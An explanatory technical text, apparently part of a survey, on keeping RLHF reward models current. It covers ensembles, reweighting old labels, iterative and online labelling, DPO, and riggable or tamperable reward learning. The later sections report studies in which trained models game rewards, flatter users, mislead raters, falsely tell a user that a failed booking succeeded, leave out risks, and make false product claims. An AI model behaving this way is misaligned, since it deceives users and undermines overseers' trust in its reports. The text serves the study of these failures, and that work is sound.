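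Afrin and Shihab's 2026 test found smaller differences between the rules. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and an ensemble of five judges chose one answer per problem. Choosing by the mean score gave correct answers to 12 problems, compared with 13 for both the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules and 9 for the best single judge. No rule was reliably better than the mean. Averaged over all possible panels, using five judges instead of one improved the choices slightly and made the chosen answers' scores less inflated. The test covered only one task and a weak model that usually failed, and no policy was trained on the scores, so it doesn't overturn the results of Coste and colleagues for PPO.

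Errors shared by all the reward models limit every rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because some errors appeared in every model. Ensembles whose networks differed from the start of pretraining, the initial training on general text, worked better than those whose networks differed only in fine-tuning. Training such networks separately takes a lot of compute for large language models but little for small robot reward models.

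In a running loop, conservative scoring also discourages the policy from exploring the behaviour about which the reward model is most uncertain. Asking people to judge a few uncertain examples before penalising the rest can reduce this problem.

### Reweighting the old labels

If new labels are unavailable, designers can refit the reward model to the old labels, giving more weight to comparisons that resemble current behaviour. Ackermann and colleagues' version, off-policy corrected reward modelling, addresses the inconsistency described in the previous section.

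For a labelled pair of responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ to prompt $s$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi^i(a_1\mid s)\,\pi^i(a_2\mid s)}{\pi^1(a_1\mid s)\,\pi^1(a_2\mid s)}$$

where $\pi^i$ is the current policy and $\pi^1$ the policy that wrote the responses. If the current policy makes both responses twice as likely, the label counts four times. If it makes one twice as likely and the other half as likely, the weight is 1.

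Importance weighting is a standard statistical correction for data from the wrong distribution. It weights each old labelled pair by the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. That probability depends on the prompt, on how likely the policy is to write each response, and on how people choose between them. Only the policy has changed, so the other factors cancel. On average, the weighted loss on old pairs then equals the ordinary loss on pairs from the current policy.

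Recomputing the weights after every policy update would be too slow, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. Collect labels on responses from the initial policy and fit the reward model with equal weights.
2. Train the policy with PPO on a fixed number of new responses, usually 100,000.
3. Calculate a weight for every old label and refit the reward model.
4. Reset the critic and the optimiser's stored averages. Measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the initial one.
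5. Train the policy again, and repeat from step 3 if needed.

The change in the KL penalty keeps the policy near the behaviour for which the new reward model should be most accurate.

The main experiments covered summaries of Reddit posts and short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs. The table shows how often the same model preferred the final policy's response to a reference response.

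| Task and policy | Standard training | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The largest summarisation model used GRPO instead of PPO. In summarisation, standard training and the three-stage method used the same number of new responses, and the gains were large. The gains in chat were only 2 to 4 points. Only the first row averages several runs, so small differences in the other rows are uncertain. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three.

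In the 1-billion-parameter summarisation experiment, the method increased total training time from 549 to 653 minutes. Further stages brought smaller gains, from 71.7% with three stages to 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five in a single run.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the weights. In another single run, standard PPO reached 59.6%. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Weakening the original KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

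### How much the weights can correct

Importance weights can become extreme because they multiply a ratio for every token. A ratio of 1.02 per token gives a weight of about 7 over 100 tokens across the two responses, and about 20,000 over 500. If one label had a weight of 20,000 and 1,000 others had a weight of 1, that one label would account for about 95% of the total weight, and the reward model would be fitted almost entirely to it.

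Ackermann and colleagues' theoretical bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If the part of the bound due to random sampling grew sevenfold, offsetting the increase would take 49 times as many labels.

They therefore flattened the weights by raising them to a small power, $\eta$. The language-model experiments used $\eta = 0.001$, which turns a weight of 20,000 into 1.01. Even if one raw weight were $e^{100}$ times another, the flattened weights would differ by only about 11%. They also used a related adjustment that further limits large weights. With both adjustments, most labels probably counted almost equally.

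Stronger weighting did not steadily improve win rates. With two stages, they were 74.3% at $\eta=0.001$, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for standard PPO. The reported comparisons don't include a reward model refitted at each stage with exactly equal weights, so they don't separate the effect of weighting from that of refitting. The clearest evidence for weighting itself comes from the small two-number task described earlier, where Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights.

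The method also needs the original policy's probability for every labelled response. Designers who generated the responses themselves can usually calculate it, but public datasets often contain responses from unknown models or from people.

Most importantly, weighting can't add information that the labels lack. If a few labels in the spin example compared 4 with 5, giving them more weight would pull the reward model's slope from 0.6 towards 0.1. If every label compared spins between 1.5 and 2.5, the model couldn't learn from any weighting that the reward peaks at 5. A language model gives every response some probability, so the weights always exist in theory, but a finite dataset contains only responses the old policy generated. Reweighting is therefore most promising when there are many varied labels and the policy hasn't moved far, and designers need to collect new labels when those conditions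 don't hold.

### Symptoms and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model predicts old labels well but is overconfident on fresh ones | Reward-model lag | Compare confidence with accuracy on random current pairs | Label current behaviour and refit |
| Predicted reward rises but people see no improvement | Overoptimisation | Compare with a saved policy and read the highest-scoring responses | Return to an earlier policy and refit before continuing |
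| Ensemble members disagree more about current behaviour | Too few relevant labels | Ask people about the disputed examples | Add labels and score cautiously in the meantime |
| Ensemble members agree but people disagree with them | A shared error | Use people or an independent judge | Label the error and use more varied networks |
| Predicted reward jumps immediately after a refit | A change in zero point or scale | Score the same stored responses with both reward models | Normalise the scores |
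| Fresh labels match predictions but an outside measure worsens | Consistent human mistakes | Ask a better-informed judge | Improve the instructions or the labelling process |

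## Running the loop for language models

A person can compare two clips of a simulated robot in a few seconds. Comparing two written responses takes longer, because the person has to read the prompt and both responses and may need to check facts. Developers usually hire outside labellers, who need instructions, training and supervision, so a batch of labels can take days to come back. A policy could finish a training run in that time. Most developers of language models have therefore alternated between rounds of labelling and training.

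### How rounds replaced continuous labelling

OpenAI researchers first tried to run all three processes at once, as in the 2017 design. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts and to continue stories in a given style. Labellers picked the best of four responses to each prompt. The policy trained on 2 million responses, and the number of labels due by response $n$ was

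$$l(n)=N_0+(N-N_0)\left(1-\Big(1-\frac{n}{2{,}000{,}000}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $N_0$ is the number collected before training and $N$ the final total. Three quarters of the later labels were due in the first half of training, and only 1% in the last tenth. If the labellers fell behind, the program paused the policy. It also kept at least 1,000 queries waiting for them, so that they didn't run out of work.

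Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times during the run. Each time, they started from the original language model with a new final layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. They spaced the refits evenly by number of labels, so refits became less frequent as labelling slowed. If they divided the later labels into 20 equal parts, the first refit came after about 51,000 responses and the last after about 1.55 million, leaving the reward unchanged for the final 450,000. They normalised each version's scores using the original model's responses.

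They compared this with a reward model trained on 60,000 labels, all for the original model's responses. People preferred the policy trained with continuous labelling in 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts, according to the results table, although the introduction gives 71%. They preferred it in 65% of comparisons for news articles. On the style tasks, the two approaches worked equally well with 5,000 labels each.

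The advantage in summarisation is less certain than it appears from these figures. On Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 continuous labels also lost 60% of its comparisons with one that had only 30,000. The extra labels probably didn't make the policy worse, so chance differences between training runs can apparently be as large as the effect of fresh labels.

Ziegler and colleagues still concluded that the best summaries required continuous labelling, but they planned to stop using it. A bug in any one process broke the whole run, and it was hard to change one part while the others were running. Quality control was also difficult, because the reward model might already have trained on a labeller's poor answers before anyone noticed them.

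In this way, the researchers failed to notice that their summarisation policies were learning to copy whole sentences, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, probably because copying is quick to check and rarely introduces errors. The researchers hadn't wanted a policy that mostly copied, but they didn't correct the labellers in time.

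In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues switched to large batches, mainly to improve the labels. They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). To check whether the labellers' standards were drifting, the researchers also included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a fixed model in most batches. The rate at which labellers preferred the human-written summaries stayed roughly constant.

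After each batch of labels, Stiennon and colleagues could retrain the reward model on every label collected so far. Its four successive training sets contained about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels. Each policy started from a model that had learned only from human-written summaries, and the critic started as a copy of the reward model, so neither had been trained against an earlier reward model. They had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from, and only about 23% of the final labels involve a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

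Anthropic researchers ran the rounds more regularly in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In each round, they gave crowdworkers their latest chat models and trained a new model on the preferences they collected. The rounds were typically weekly, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that they did this because of reward-model lag.

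The Anthropic team deployed several model snapshots at once, from different rounds and different points in training, to keep the responses varied. In their first comparison, the model trained in rounds did better than one trained on a single static dataset, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings.

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, on a similar weekly schedule. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout. New labels therefore adjusted a reward model that already had broad coverage.

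Another reason to work in rounds is that updating a language model takes a lot of computation. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes large batches of labels and infrequent policy updates for this reason.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Developers who work in rounds have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. Lorenz Wolf and colleagues compared the options in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, stood in for people. Each round had three steps:

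1. The previous round's policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labels the better one.
2. A reward model with 70 million parameters trains on the labels for five passes.
3. A policy with 410 million parameters trains on the reward model for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very light KL penalty of 0.0001.

They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every design eight times with different random seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy on 2,000 instructions that it hadn't trained on. The table lists the options they compared.

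| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Latest round only; a sample of all rounds, with the total held constant; all labels pooled | Pooling was best |
| Reward models | Latest only; mean score of all; lowest score of all; one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy | Restart from the supervised model; start part of the way towards the last policy; continue from the last policy | Restarting was the most reliable |

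Pooling helped most at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 from the supervised model. Its advantage probably comes mainly from the number of labels, because by the fourth round the pooled set had 4,000 and the other two sets had 1,000 each. Mixing old and new labels without increasing the total was only slightly better than using the latest ones alone. In earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 labels were barely better than chance, so 1,000 may be too few. Pooling also suits a policy that restarts each round, because the policy has to repeat its early behaviour, and the latest labels cover little of it.

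Fresh labels helped even without a larger training set. A fourth-round reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 labels led to better policies than the first-round model, which also had 1,000. The experiment didn't include a single round with 4,000 labels on the supervised model's responses, so it can't show how much of the gain from pooling rounds came from fresh responses and how much from extra labels.

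Combining reward models was meant to retain old information without retraining on old labels. Neither averaging the models' scores nor averaging their weights clearly improved on using the latest reward model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, the mean-score and lowest-score rules improved considerably and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Both rules require running every past reward model during policy training, so they need more computation each round, whereas averaging the weights leaves only one network to run.

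To start a policy part of the way towards the last one, Wolf and colleagues averaged two sets of weights,

$$\theta_k^{\text{init}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

where $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{init}}$ are the weights at the start of the previous round and $\theta_{k-1}$ those at the end. With $\eta=1$, the policy continues from where it stopped. With $\eta=0.5$, it keeps half of the last round's change.

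For policies that continued from the last round, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The averaged policies improved in each round, but averaging couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimised badly. Restarting avoided inherited overoptimisation, but each round had to repeat the previous round's training, which also limits how far the policy can improve.

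Over the four rounds, the gap between predicted and gold scores narrowed. Most designs improved little after the third round, and all of them still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth. More rounds might not remove it. The process settles only at a reward model that stays the same after a policy has trained on it and labellers have judged the results. Known theory guarantees steady progress towards such a point under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model changes the policy's responses only slightly. PPO generally doesn't meet this condition, because a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy.

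The models were small, and the policy trained for a long time on few labels. Companies that collect many more labels per round may see less overoptimisation, but they face the same three choices.

### Reward models that change during training

Some recent systems update the reward model more often than once a round, because their new labels don't depend on hired labellers. Wang and colleagues' scoring network, described earlier, learns at every step from comparisons with critiques that people wrote in advance, so no one has to be available to label during training.

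Wang and colleagues measured an increase in the time per training step from 156 to 196 seconds (26%) for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and from 655 to 766 seconds (17%) for a 32-billion-parameter policy. These figures depend on comparing critiques while the policy is still generating others. When the two jobs ran one after the other, each step took 289 seconds for the smaller model.

Updates can also be much less frequent. *CAFE* (2026) trains a language model to search for information and to give feedback on its own searches. The researchers alternated 100 steps of reinforcement learning with one preference update of the feedback role, and repeated this cycle five times. Both roles share weights, so each feedback update also changes the policy. The researchers kept these updates small and rare so that they wouldn't override what the policy had learned about searching.

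Labels could also come from ordinary use. In *LLM-Auction*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a chatbot that includes advertisements in its answers. In each round, the chatbot first answers users while its weights stay fixed. The developers then refit a model that predicts clicks, have the chatbot write several answers to each request, and train it to prefer the answer with the highest predicted value. They alternate the two kinds of update to limit reward-model lag. Clicks would arrive continuously in a real product, but they are a poor substitute for considered judgements of an answer's quality, and the experiments used only simulated users.

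### Updating after every 64 labels

The strongest evidence for frequent updates comes from a 2026 study by Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which compared several update schedules using the same simulated rater. The policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. The rater used a larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, to score both responses in each pair. It converted the scores into a preference probability and drew the label at random from it, so the labels contained some noise. Training used 200,000 prompts in batches of 64, with one label per prompt.

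They tested four methods:

- Offline: collect every label on the initial policy's responses, fit the reward model once, then train the policy.
- Periodic: after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, train a new reward model and a new policy on all the labels so far. The new policy writes the responses for the next 400 batches.
- Online: update the existing reward model and policy after every batch.
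- Information-directed: update online, and choose the queries whose answers the reward model is least certain about.

Periodic training did better than offline training, and Asghari and colleagues say that the improvement grows as the period gets shorter. But shorter periods require more computation, because every round trains on all the earlier labels again. After seven rounds, the successive reward models have processed 28 rounds' worth of labels. Collecting the same number of labels with periods half as long would raise this to about 52. Online training avoids this repetition by adjusting the existing models with each new batch.

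In the online method, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt in a batch, and the rater compares two of them chosen at random. The program updates the reward model with the answers and then uses it to train the policy. For a pair of responses $Y$ and $Y'$, the main part of the policy update is

$$\Big(\hat P[Y\succ Y']-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi(Y)$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(Y)$ is the change in the weights that makes $Y$ more likely, and $\hat P$ is the reward model's predicted probability that the rater prefers $Y$. The program also makes the same update with the two responses swapped. Another term keeps the policy close to a running average of its recent weights, so the reference moves with the policy.

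Without the constant $\varepsilon$, the signals for the two responses are equal and opposite. If the reward model gives $Y$ a 70% chance of winning, $Y$ gets a signal of 0.2 and $Y'$ gets −0.2. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods worked for a while in this form, but then their win rate fell sharply. Going back to a version saved before the drop, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than their own method.

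They added a small positive $\varepsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both signals. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, for example, the signals become 0.25 and −0.15. Training then no longer collapsed, even without a lower learning rate.

One plausible explanation is that making a response less likely makes everything else the policy could write more likely, including nonsense. The nudge pushes the policy back towards text it already tends to write. Asghari and colleagues sampled each token from only the five most likely, which would strengthen this effect because the nudge then moves probability away from all the others.

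### Choosing queries by uncertainty

The information-directed method picks one of the 120 possible pairs from the 16 responses for the rater to compare. Each of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicts the result for every pair, and the method chooses the pair on which their predictions vary most.

This is the disagreement rule from 2017 with more networks. They all share the reward model's main body, so together they add less than 5% to its size. Each network has a trained part and a fixed random part. The random parts make the networks disagree about unfamiliar responses. As labels arrive, the trained parts learn to cancel the random ones on responses similar to the labeled ones, so the networks disagree less about those responses.

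In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a label could only reveal a preference about wording. The pair with the most disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral", where a label trains the reward model on which answer is right.

With this method, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate against the initial policy as offline training with 200,000. The offline method was a reasonably strong comparison because the researchers saved its policy regularly during training and kept the version that did best on separate test prompts, which limited the damage from overoptimisation. In earlier tests with robots and games, choosing queries by disagreement often helped only slightly, so this result is some evidence that the rule works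 better for language models. A prompt has many possible answers with different meanings, and the program can sample 16 of them with little computation before a rater reads two.

### What the tenfold gain depends on

The same simulated rater supplied the labels and graded the final policies. The grading used 1,000 new prompts, so the policies couldn't succeed just by memorising training examples. But if the simulator overrates long or confident answers, a policy that learns to write them gets a higher win rate, and nothing in the experiment would reveal the mistake. A method that learns the rater's preferences faster will also learn its errors faster. Human labellers disagree with one another and change their standards over time, whereas the simulator had one fixed set of preferences.

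The simulator also returns labels immediately. The online method needs about 310 batches to collect 20,000 labels, and each update can't start until the previous batch is labelled. If people took a day to return each batch, the run would last more than ten months. If they took an hour, working around the clock, it would last about 13 days. Training could continue while people label, with some delay between each response and its label, but Asghari and colleagues didn't test this.

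It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from updating often. Periodic training reset the reward model and the policy to their initial weights every round, while online training kept updating the existing weights. Online training also used the nudge and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses, whereas periodic training used random pairs. A fair test of update frequency would change only the number of labels between updates.

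Asghari and colleagues also project that 1 million labels would match 1 billion offline labels, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels with the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method, and extended both curves. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the information-directed method grows as a power of the number of labels that method uses. Matches at 20,000 to 200,000 and at 1 million to 1 billion imply a power of about 2.2. If the true power were 1.5, a million labels would match about 71 million offline labels, and the gain would be about 71 times. The largest offline run had 200,000 labels, so the projection extends its curve by a factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. If offline training levelled off earlier, no number of offline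 labels would be enough. The tenfold gain was measured directly and is much more secure.

The study seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues, who found that restarting the policy was safest. The results may differ because of how far the policy moves between refits. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained for 6,000 steps on a reward model fitted to at most a few thousand labels, so it had time to exploit the model's errors and lose variety before any correction arrived. In the DeepMind experiment, new labels arrived after every small change to the policy. A developer who can only get labels every week or so is closer to Wolf and colleagues' situation and has more reason to restart.

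### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model altogether. Suppose the aim is to maximise a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible policy then has a known form:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives

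$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, and training on the labels adjusts the policy directly.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. If the policy makes the preferred response twice as likely as the reference does, and the other response half as likely, the implied rewards differ by $0.1\times(\log 2+\log 2)=0.139$. The predicted chance that a person chooses the preferred response is then 53%. Further training on this label would widen the difference in implied rewards.

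The original, offline form of DPO uses a fixed set of labels. In online DPO, the current policy writes two responses, a label is collected for them, the policy is trained on that pair, and the process repeats. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) argues for a version that works in rounds. New responses let the labels cover more of what the policy could write and reduce the mismatch between the labels and its current behaviour. The paper notes that the best-known successes with rounds used PPO and that outside researchers couldn't see their full data and training details, so it provides a recipe those researchers can reproduce.

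The main advantage for a running loop is that each label updates the policy and its implied reward together, so there is no separate reward model to become outdated. There is also no critic to keep up to date, and fewer large networks have to fit in memory. By comparison, Stiennon and colleagues trained with a policy, a reward model and a critic that were all the same size.

The disadvantage is that each label trains the policy only on the two responses that the labeller saw. A reward model can score any number of further responses without more human work. In the DeepMind study, the online method added 64 unlabelled prompts to each batch of 64 labelled ones and used four ordered pairs of responses for each prompt, or 512 pairs in total. The labeller had compared the responses in only 128 of these pairs, and the reward model supplied the training signal for the other 384.

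This may explain why Asghari and colleagues couldn't make online training work as well without a reward model. Their best version without one improved somewhat on offline training but was clearly worse than their online method with a reward model. They tested only one policy and one simulated rater, and developed all their methods by trial and error, so another version of online DPO might do better. They acknowledge that several earlier papers found such methods promising.

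Developers can also combine the two approaches by using DPO to update the policy and a reward model to decide which response is better. Zhao and colleagues used this combination in their advertising system, and Noukhovitch and colleagues used it in their tests of stale responses. The policy can then train on far more pairs than people have labelled, and training needs no critic, but the reward model can still fall behind the policy.

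## When the policy influences its own feedback

New labels can correct a lagging reward model. But the policy produces the behaviour that people label, so it partly determines what the reward model learns next. Refitting more often doesn't change this or correct raters' consistent mistakes, as the spin example showed.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied an extreme case, in which an agent learns its reward function while maximising it and can foresee how its actions will affect what it learns. In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer settles the matter. Banking is the easier career, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor reward function pays 1. What the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on how the parents would answer:

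| Parents' answers | Asking the mother | Asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, with either career equally likely | 50% banker | 50% banker | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answers independently, 50% banker | 50% banker | 50% banker | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

The formal definitions use the history $h$, the full record of the agent's actions and observations. After each history, the learning process gives every reward function $R$ a probability, which produces an expected reward function $e(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$. The process is unriggable if the average of $e(h)$ is the same for every policy, from any point in the run onwards. Otherwise it is riggable. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment $\mu$, and the agent just finds out which environment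 it is in:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The second row of the table fails this stricter test. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain of "banker", and a child who asks the father becomes certain of "doctor", so no single $P(R\mid\mu)$ can fit both.

In a riggable process, an agent may accept a loss under every reward function it could learn. Suppose that, in the third row, asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking the father is now better under both reward functions, by 10 to 9 for banker and by 1 to 0 for doctor. But the child expects a reward of 9 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, so the child asks the mother.

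The agent may also choose not to learn from feedback. In one simulation, both parents would have answered "doctor", but the agent asked neither and gave the banker and doctor reward functions equal weight. It went straight for the banker's money, which scored 4.9 under that weighting but −0.1 under the doctor reward function. Going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have scored 0.9 under the doctor reward function.

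Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, given a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policy. They also prove that the best policy in an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss under all the possible reward functions. In any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the best policy does accept such a loss. The proofs assume finite sets of actions and observations, runs of fixed length, and an agent that knows the relevant probabilities and maximises the reward function it will have learned by the end.

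An unriggable process can still lead to very bad behaviour. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to win with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable, but the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

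### Whether the ordinary loop creates this incentive

According to Armstrong and colleagues, a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The preference loop fits this description, since different clips lead to different labels and so to different rewards. But Armstrong and colleagues' agent maximises the reward it will eventually learn, whereas Christiano and colleagues' policy maximises the current reward model's score.

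Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this difference. If $\hat r_t$ is the reward function in force at step $t$, and the agent is choosing an action at step $k$, the two objectives are

$$\sum_{t>k}\hat r_t(s_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_{t>k}\hat r_k(s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. An agent with the first objective can gain by changing later reward functions. The second objective, current-reward optimisation, judges all future states by today's reward function, so a more generous one tomorrow adds nothing.

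Their example is a grid where an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, but the agent can also alter it. With the first objective, the best policy is to make both rocks and diamonds give reward, then collect both.

Current-reward optimisation alone doesn't guarantee the intended result. An agent that takes into account that a new reward function will change its later actions avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its present reward function will always guide it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Everitt and colleagues show that this second kind of agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, provided that the reward function doesn't directly affect the world and its scores depend only on the state.

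Ordinary preference-based training is close to this second kind. Each policy update holds the reward model fixed and includes no prediction of the next refit. If the replay buffer is relabelled, the same reward model also scores every stored step. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may matter too, because off-policy methods such as Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to the reward, while some on-policy methods may account for them.

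The separation weakens if the policy trains on returns that span a refit. Suppose Hopper has two ways of moving, A and B, and both earn 0.5 per step. Clips of A happen to impress people, so after the next refit the policy earns 0.8 per step, compared with 0.5 if it had shown them B. Over the 100 steps before the refit, both earn 50. Over 200 steps with the refit in the middle, A earns 130 and B earns 100, so training favours A partly for its effect on the reward model. In practice this signal would be weak, because each refit depends on many clips. Designers can remove it by scoring all the steps in an update with the same reward model.

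The problem hardly arises for a single written response, because the reward model scores the whole response at once. In longer conversations, though, early advice may change how a person rates later messages.

### How mistakes become rewards

A policy can learn to exploit people's mistakes even if it has no incentive to change the reward model. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are confidently worded but no better than the rest, and people prefer the confident answer in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that fits these labels scores confident answers $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$ higher. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $e^{0.405/0.1}$, or about 58, which raises their share from 5% to 75%.

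Fresh labels confirm the 60% preference. If the developers then measure the KL penalty from the new policy, another round of training raises the share of answers that raters overrate to over 99%. Training makes these answers more common even if the policy doesn't predict or understand the raters.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, may grow in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often left unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both were responsible. The paper develops a theory that traces the effect from biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to the policy.

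### Experiments on misled raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with human raters, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For 250 questions per task, raters judged outputs from before and after training, with 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program. The raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had produced an output.

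For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and the other on judgements of similar answers. For the programs, they imitated how their raters checked code by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
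| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The raters spent as much time on the trained model's outputs as on the original's, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain their errors.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the cause of these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was never given the passages. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score answers only on how convincing they sounded.

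Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. In this rerun, accuracy rose with the predicted reward, from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new language model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the missing text accounts for much of the difference.

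They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human study. The original raters did approve more wrong answers, so the experiment still suggests that training can make a policy more persuasive when its reward can't measure correctness, but it is weak evidence that this happens in a normal, well-built system.

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and consider it clearer when developers train on feedback from users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. In each round, the latest chatbot talked to the users, received thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and was trained directly on them. The feedback always concerned the current policy, so a lagging reward model can't explain the results.

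In one task, the chatbot tried to book travel, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation made users who tried it happier in the short term, which raised their later ratings, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. This second task is an example of the longer-conversation problem described above, because the reward came partly from changing the users who gave it.

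In a therapy task, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour even when only 2% of users rewarded it for doing so. It identified these users from their background descriptions and gave the others appropriate advice. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show what training can produce when such feedback exists, but not how common that feedback is among real people.

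*RLHS* (2025) reports a similar split in a simulated marketplace. As a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction kept rising while the true value of the model's advice fell below zero. The model learned, for example, to claim falsely that a product had 8K resolution.

### What each safeguard covers

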